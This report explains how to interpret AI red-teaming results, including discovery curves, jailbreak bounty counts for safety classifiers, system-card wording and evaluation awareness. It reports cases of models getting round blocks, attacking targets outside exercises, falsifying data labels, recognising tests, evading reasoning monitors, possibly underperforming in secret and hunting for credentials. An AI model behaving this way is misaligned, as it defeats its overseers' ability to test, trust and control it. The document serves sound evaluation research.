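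Running more campaigns helps less than an average rate suggests. If every behaviour in *AuditBench* had the average 35.5% chance of discovery with ordinary chat, ten runs would all miss a given behaviour about 1% of the time. But with one type of training, the agent identified opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, ten runs would all miss it 52% of the time. With a better tool, the agent found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs, so changing the method can help far more than repeating it.

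A team should report the recovery rate for each kind of planted failure, along with the number of controls, the budget and the judge used. If the controls include flattery and invented citations but no hidden loyalties, the recovery rate is no reason to think a hidden loyalty is less likely.

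## Records from tests of deployed models

Testers of a commercial model don't know in advance which failures it has, so they can't measure a recovery rate. They can only record what they tried, for how long, and what they found. A final success rate leaves out how soon the failures appeared, and that timing helps in judging whether the testing went on long enough.

### Time to the first failure

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly an automated tester could get language-model agents to complete harmful tasks. The tester made a plan, pursued it for up to ten conversation turns, and switched to a new plan if that failed. Each run ended at the first success or after ten plans. Each of the 44 tasks was worded in four ways, giving 176 runs per model in English.

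The number of plans up to the first success is the run's time to failure. If all ten plans are unsuccessful, the run is *censored*, because the tester knows only that its time to failure is more than ten. A *discovery curve* shows the estimated share of runs that have produced a failure by each point in the budget. The usual estimate is one that Kaplan and Meier published in 1958. It first calculates the share of runs that survive s plans without a failure:

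survival(s) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d_s/n_s).

Here n_k is the number of runs still going when plan k begins, and d_k is the number in which plan k produces the first failure. The discovery curve is 1 minus survival. Take five made-up runs with a budget of ten plans:

| Run | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A | failure on plan 2 |
| B | broken off after plan 4 by a server fault |
| C | failure on plan 5 |
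| D | failure on plan 7 |
| E | no failure in ten plans |

On plan 2, one of five runs produces a failure, so survival falls to 4/5, or 0.8. By plan 5, runs A and B have ended and one of the remaining three produces a failure, so survival falls to 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53. On plan 7, one of the remaining two produces a failure, and survival falls to 0.27. The discovery curve therefore rises to 20%, 47% and 73%, and stays at 73% until the budget ends. The final value would have been 60% if B had been counted as a pass and 75% if it had been left out.

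The estimate assumes that runs end early for reasons unrelated to how close they were to finding a failure. If the provider had blocked the tester's account because run B was getting close to one, the curve would be too low.

Talokar and colleagues censored runs only at the end of the budget, so the formula reduces to the share of runs that have produced a failure so far, and the curve ends at the attack success rate. They also added up the curve's heights at all ten plans, which gives 4.5 out of a possible 10 for the made-up runs. This sum can differ between models with the same success rate. If 60% of runs produce a failure, the sum is 6 when every failure comes on the first plan and 0.6 when every failure comes on the tenth.

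In English, the tester succeeded in about 85% of runs on Qwen3-Next, 68% on DeepSeek-V3.2, 60% on Gemini 3 Flash, 44% on GPT-5.1 and 29% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The order was much the same at smaller budgets.

Talokar and colleagues compared languages by their *hazard*, the chance that the next plan succeeds when all earlier ones have failed. They compared each of six languages with English on three models, adjusting for the difficulty of each task. Five of the 18 comparisons showed a clear difference. The hazard was higher than in English for French, Ukrainian and Urdu on Gemini 3 Flash, and lower for Hindi and Telugu on Qwen3-Next. The conversations suggest that in Hindi and Telugu the agent often went along with the task but used its tools too badly for the judge to count a success, so the lower hazard doesn't mean that Qwen3-Next was safer in those languages.

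### What a flat curve leaves open

Easy tasks produce failures early and drop out, so a curve can level off while many of the remaining tasks are still vulnerable. Suppose each plan has a 50% chance of success on each of 50 easy tasks and a 2% chance on each of 50 hard ones. On average, the tester will have succeeded on 53 tasks after five plans and 59 after ten, with the tenth plan adding less than one. The curve would reach 93 after 100 plans, even though it looks nearly flat after ten.

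Even a curve that is completely flat at the end is limited evidence that further plans would fail. If none of the last five plans succeeds on any of 50 tasks, that makes 250 attempts without a success, and the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the chance of success per plan. At that rate, 90 more plans per task would produce at least one success on about two-thirds of the tasks. The calculation also assumes the plans are independent, which is generous because one model wrote them all and may have stopped producing new ideas.

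In tests on real agents, a short budget missed the most on the models that looked safest. Doubling the budget from five plans to ten raised the score, which measures how much of the harmful task the agent completed, by 7% to 8% on the three weakest models and by about 15% on GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Eight questions and 198,000 attempts

Human testers leave less orderly records. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered bounties of up to $35,000 for getting past the filters. Each participant received eight target questions and looked for a single attack that worked on all of them.

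For each question, a language model wrote a rubric listing the key details in answers from a model without safeguards. Further model calls counted how many of these details an answer contained. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. An attack that produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions was a *high-risk vulnerability*.

| System | Queries counted | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Attacks that worked on all eight |
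|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Single filter that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The paper's main claim is that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production system, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. But a footnote defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions. By that definition, the one high-risk vulnerability was universal, because it worked on at least six.

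The choice of denominator changes how safe the system sounds. One discovery in 198,000 attempts makes an attacker's success seem very unlikely. The same campaign took an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 217 eight-hour working days, and the person who made the discovery reported spending 30 hours on it. That last figure is the most relevant to the risk from a skilled and patient attacker. The attempts came at an average of one every 32 seconds, so many were probably quick variations on earlier ones rather than separate trials. Bounding a new tester's chance of success requires the number of independent campaigns, which the paper does not report.

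The denominator of the discovery rate also depends on which participants are counted. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out anyone using the free access for other work. Removing harmless queries raises the discovery rate, which errs on the side of caution. But the rule would also exclude a skilled tester whose prompts seldom set off the classifiers. It can also exclude more people when a system refuses fewer queries, which makes rates for different systems harder to compare.

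The production system has the lowest rate in the table, but one discovery is too few to establish an improvement. If it were exactly as vulnerable as the previous generation, and all queries were independent, it would account for at most one of the two systems' 14 discoveries about 15% of the time. If it were instead as vulnerable as the two-stage filter, a result this good would occur by chance about half the time. The organisers also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards after testing the first two systems.

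The two-stage filter is a rare case where a null result was later checked. In 569,000 queries, its bounty programme found no attack that worked on all eight questions. Experts working outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for the filter, using automated tools and substantial effort. The production system's count of zero comes from about a third as many queries, so it doesn't rule out that similar experts would succeed there too.

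### How a system card words its results

The card for GPT-6 Astra reports several automated adversarial tests besides those with fixed jailbreak prompts.

| Test | Search method | Budget behind the figure | What the judge scores | Wording of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks over several turns | attackers that adapt to the model's replies | n attempts, for increasing n | whether any reply could meaningfully help with harm | "promising evidence of robustness generalization" |
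| Instructions hidden in material the model reads | GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker | average per query | whether the model resists | "most robust model to prompt injection to date" |
| Users overriding higher-priority instructions | GPT-Red | average per query | whether the model resists | "saturated" |

The first test counts the model as successful only if it resists all n attempts, so its results form a survival curve, the reverse of a discovery curve. OpenAI did not use these attackers in Astra's training, which supports the cautious wording about generalisation. But GPT-Red also supplied attacks for training against prompt injection, so a high score against it is weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar attackers.

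The share of hidden-instruction queries resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which supports a claim of improvement. But if each query independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 queries would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. "Saturated" refers to a score of 99.99%, at which the test can hardly show further progress. At that score, an attacker with 10,000 independent queries would still have a 63% chance of at least one success.

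Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its caution against reading too much into tests that Astra never failed. Other results in the card show why this caution was needed. When a second model blocked a command, Astra never tried to get round the block, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs. But when the obstacle was a warning from the software environment, such as an access error, Astra persisted against the warning's intent in 19% of runs.

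Astra never used the planted shortcut in OpenAI's hacking exercises, but in simulated exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. This fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. OpenAI's zeros are therefore evidence that Astra did not fail in that test, but they are not enough to conclude that it respects restrictions in general.

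### When the model recognises the test

A null result is also less informative if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. The problem predates Astra. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested.

Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of real tasks but never does so when it detects a test. If it detects a random half of the test runs, the measured rate will be 0.5%, and a tester who knows that half were detected can double it to get the true rate. But if it detects exactly the runs that offer a chance to misbehave, the measured rate will be zero, and no correction can recover the true rate.

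Apollo Research tested Astra for deception. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. Taken alone, the second result puts an upper bound of 0.015% on the falsification rate with that kind of prompt. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

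A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is, because it might attack a target it believes is simulated when it would not attack a real one. Astra often considered whether AISI's exercises were simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected Astra's attacks.

OpenAI tried to limit the problem by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. The reduction was about 57% after excluding tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated, so openly stated awareness of evaluation doesn't explain the improvement. This check can't detect awareness that a model doesn't write down. OpenAI warns in a separate article that reasoning about being evaluated may not stay visible as training continues. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that it would probably not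 catch Astra deliberately underperforming in secret.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. This evasion makes it harder to measure how often the model recognises evaluations, because testers look for signs of recognition in that reasoning.

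Search could make models more likely to recognise that they are being tested, although none of these records measures this. A genetic search can combine slang, formal politeness and random typos in ways that few users would. An adaptive attacker that returns to the same forbidden subject turn after turn leaves that pattern visible in the conversation. If the model recognises all such prompts as tests and behaves well, they all score alike and the search is stuck on a plateau. If it recognises only some of them, the search will tend to keep the others, because they produce more failures. This selection may gradually make the prompts harder to recognise, but only if some of the starting prompts already pass as real.

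Testers could check for this by mixing search prompts with real ones and asking a judge to pick out the real ones. OpenAI did something similar with its replayed tasks. When a judge saw an original run beside Astra's replay, it mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

### Official requirements and ordinary tests

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing. The accompanying code of practice calls for state-of-the-art evaluations. Neither specifies a failure rate, number of queries or confidence level that would make testing adequate. Because the state of the art advances, a search that met the standard one year may be too weak the next, even if the model hasn't changed.

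American guidance leaves a similar gap. The AI Risk Management Framework from the standards agency NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation may tolerate. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) notes that NIST's catalogue of security controls calls for red-team exercises that reflect real-world conditions. This requirement does not specify how many exercises are enough. The paper also reports that the field has no agreed criteria for assessing red teaming of AI.

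Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming is only a small part of the tools a developer needs, and that monitoring must continue after release because earlier testing cannot reveal every problem. The records above support combining red teaming with ordinary tests on realistic tasks. In OpenAI's replay of staff coding tasks, Astra did better than Sol overall but was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. The planted-shortcut test, on which Astra scored perfectly, did not reveal this regression.

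Ordinary traffic also shows how much a safeguard disrupts normal use. A filter that refused every request would pass any jailbreak test, so Cunningham and colleagues ran the production system on a month of real traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of queries. They also found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks even when the classifiers worked properly, and concluded that developers need to test the system end to end.
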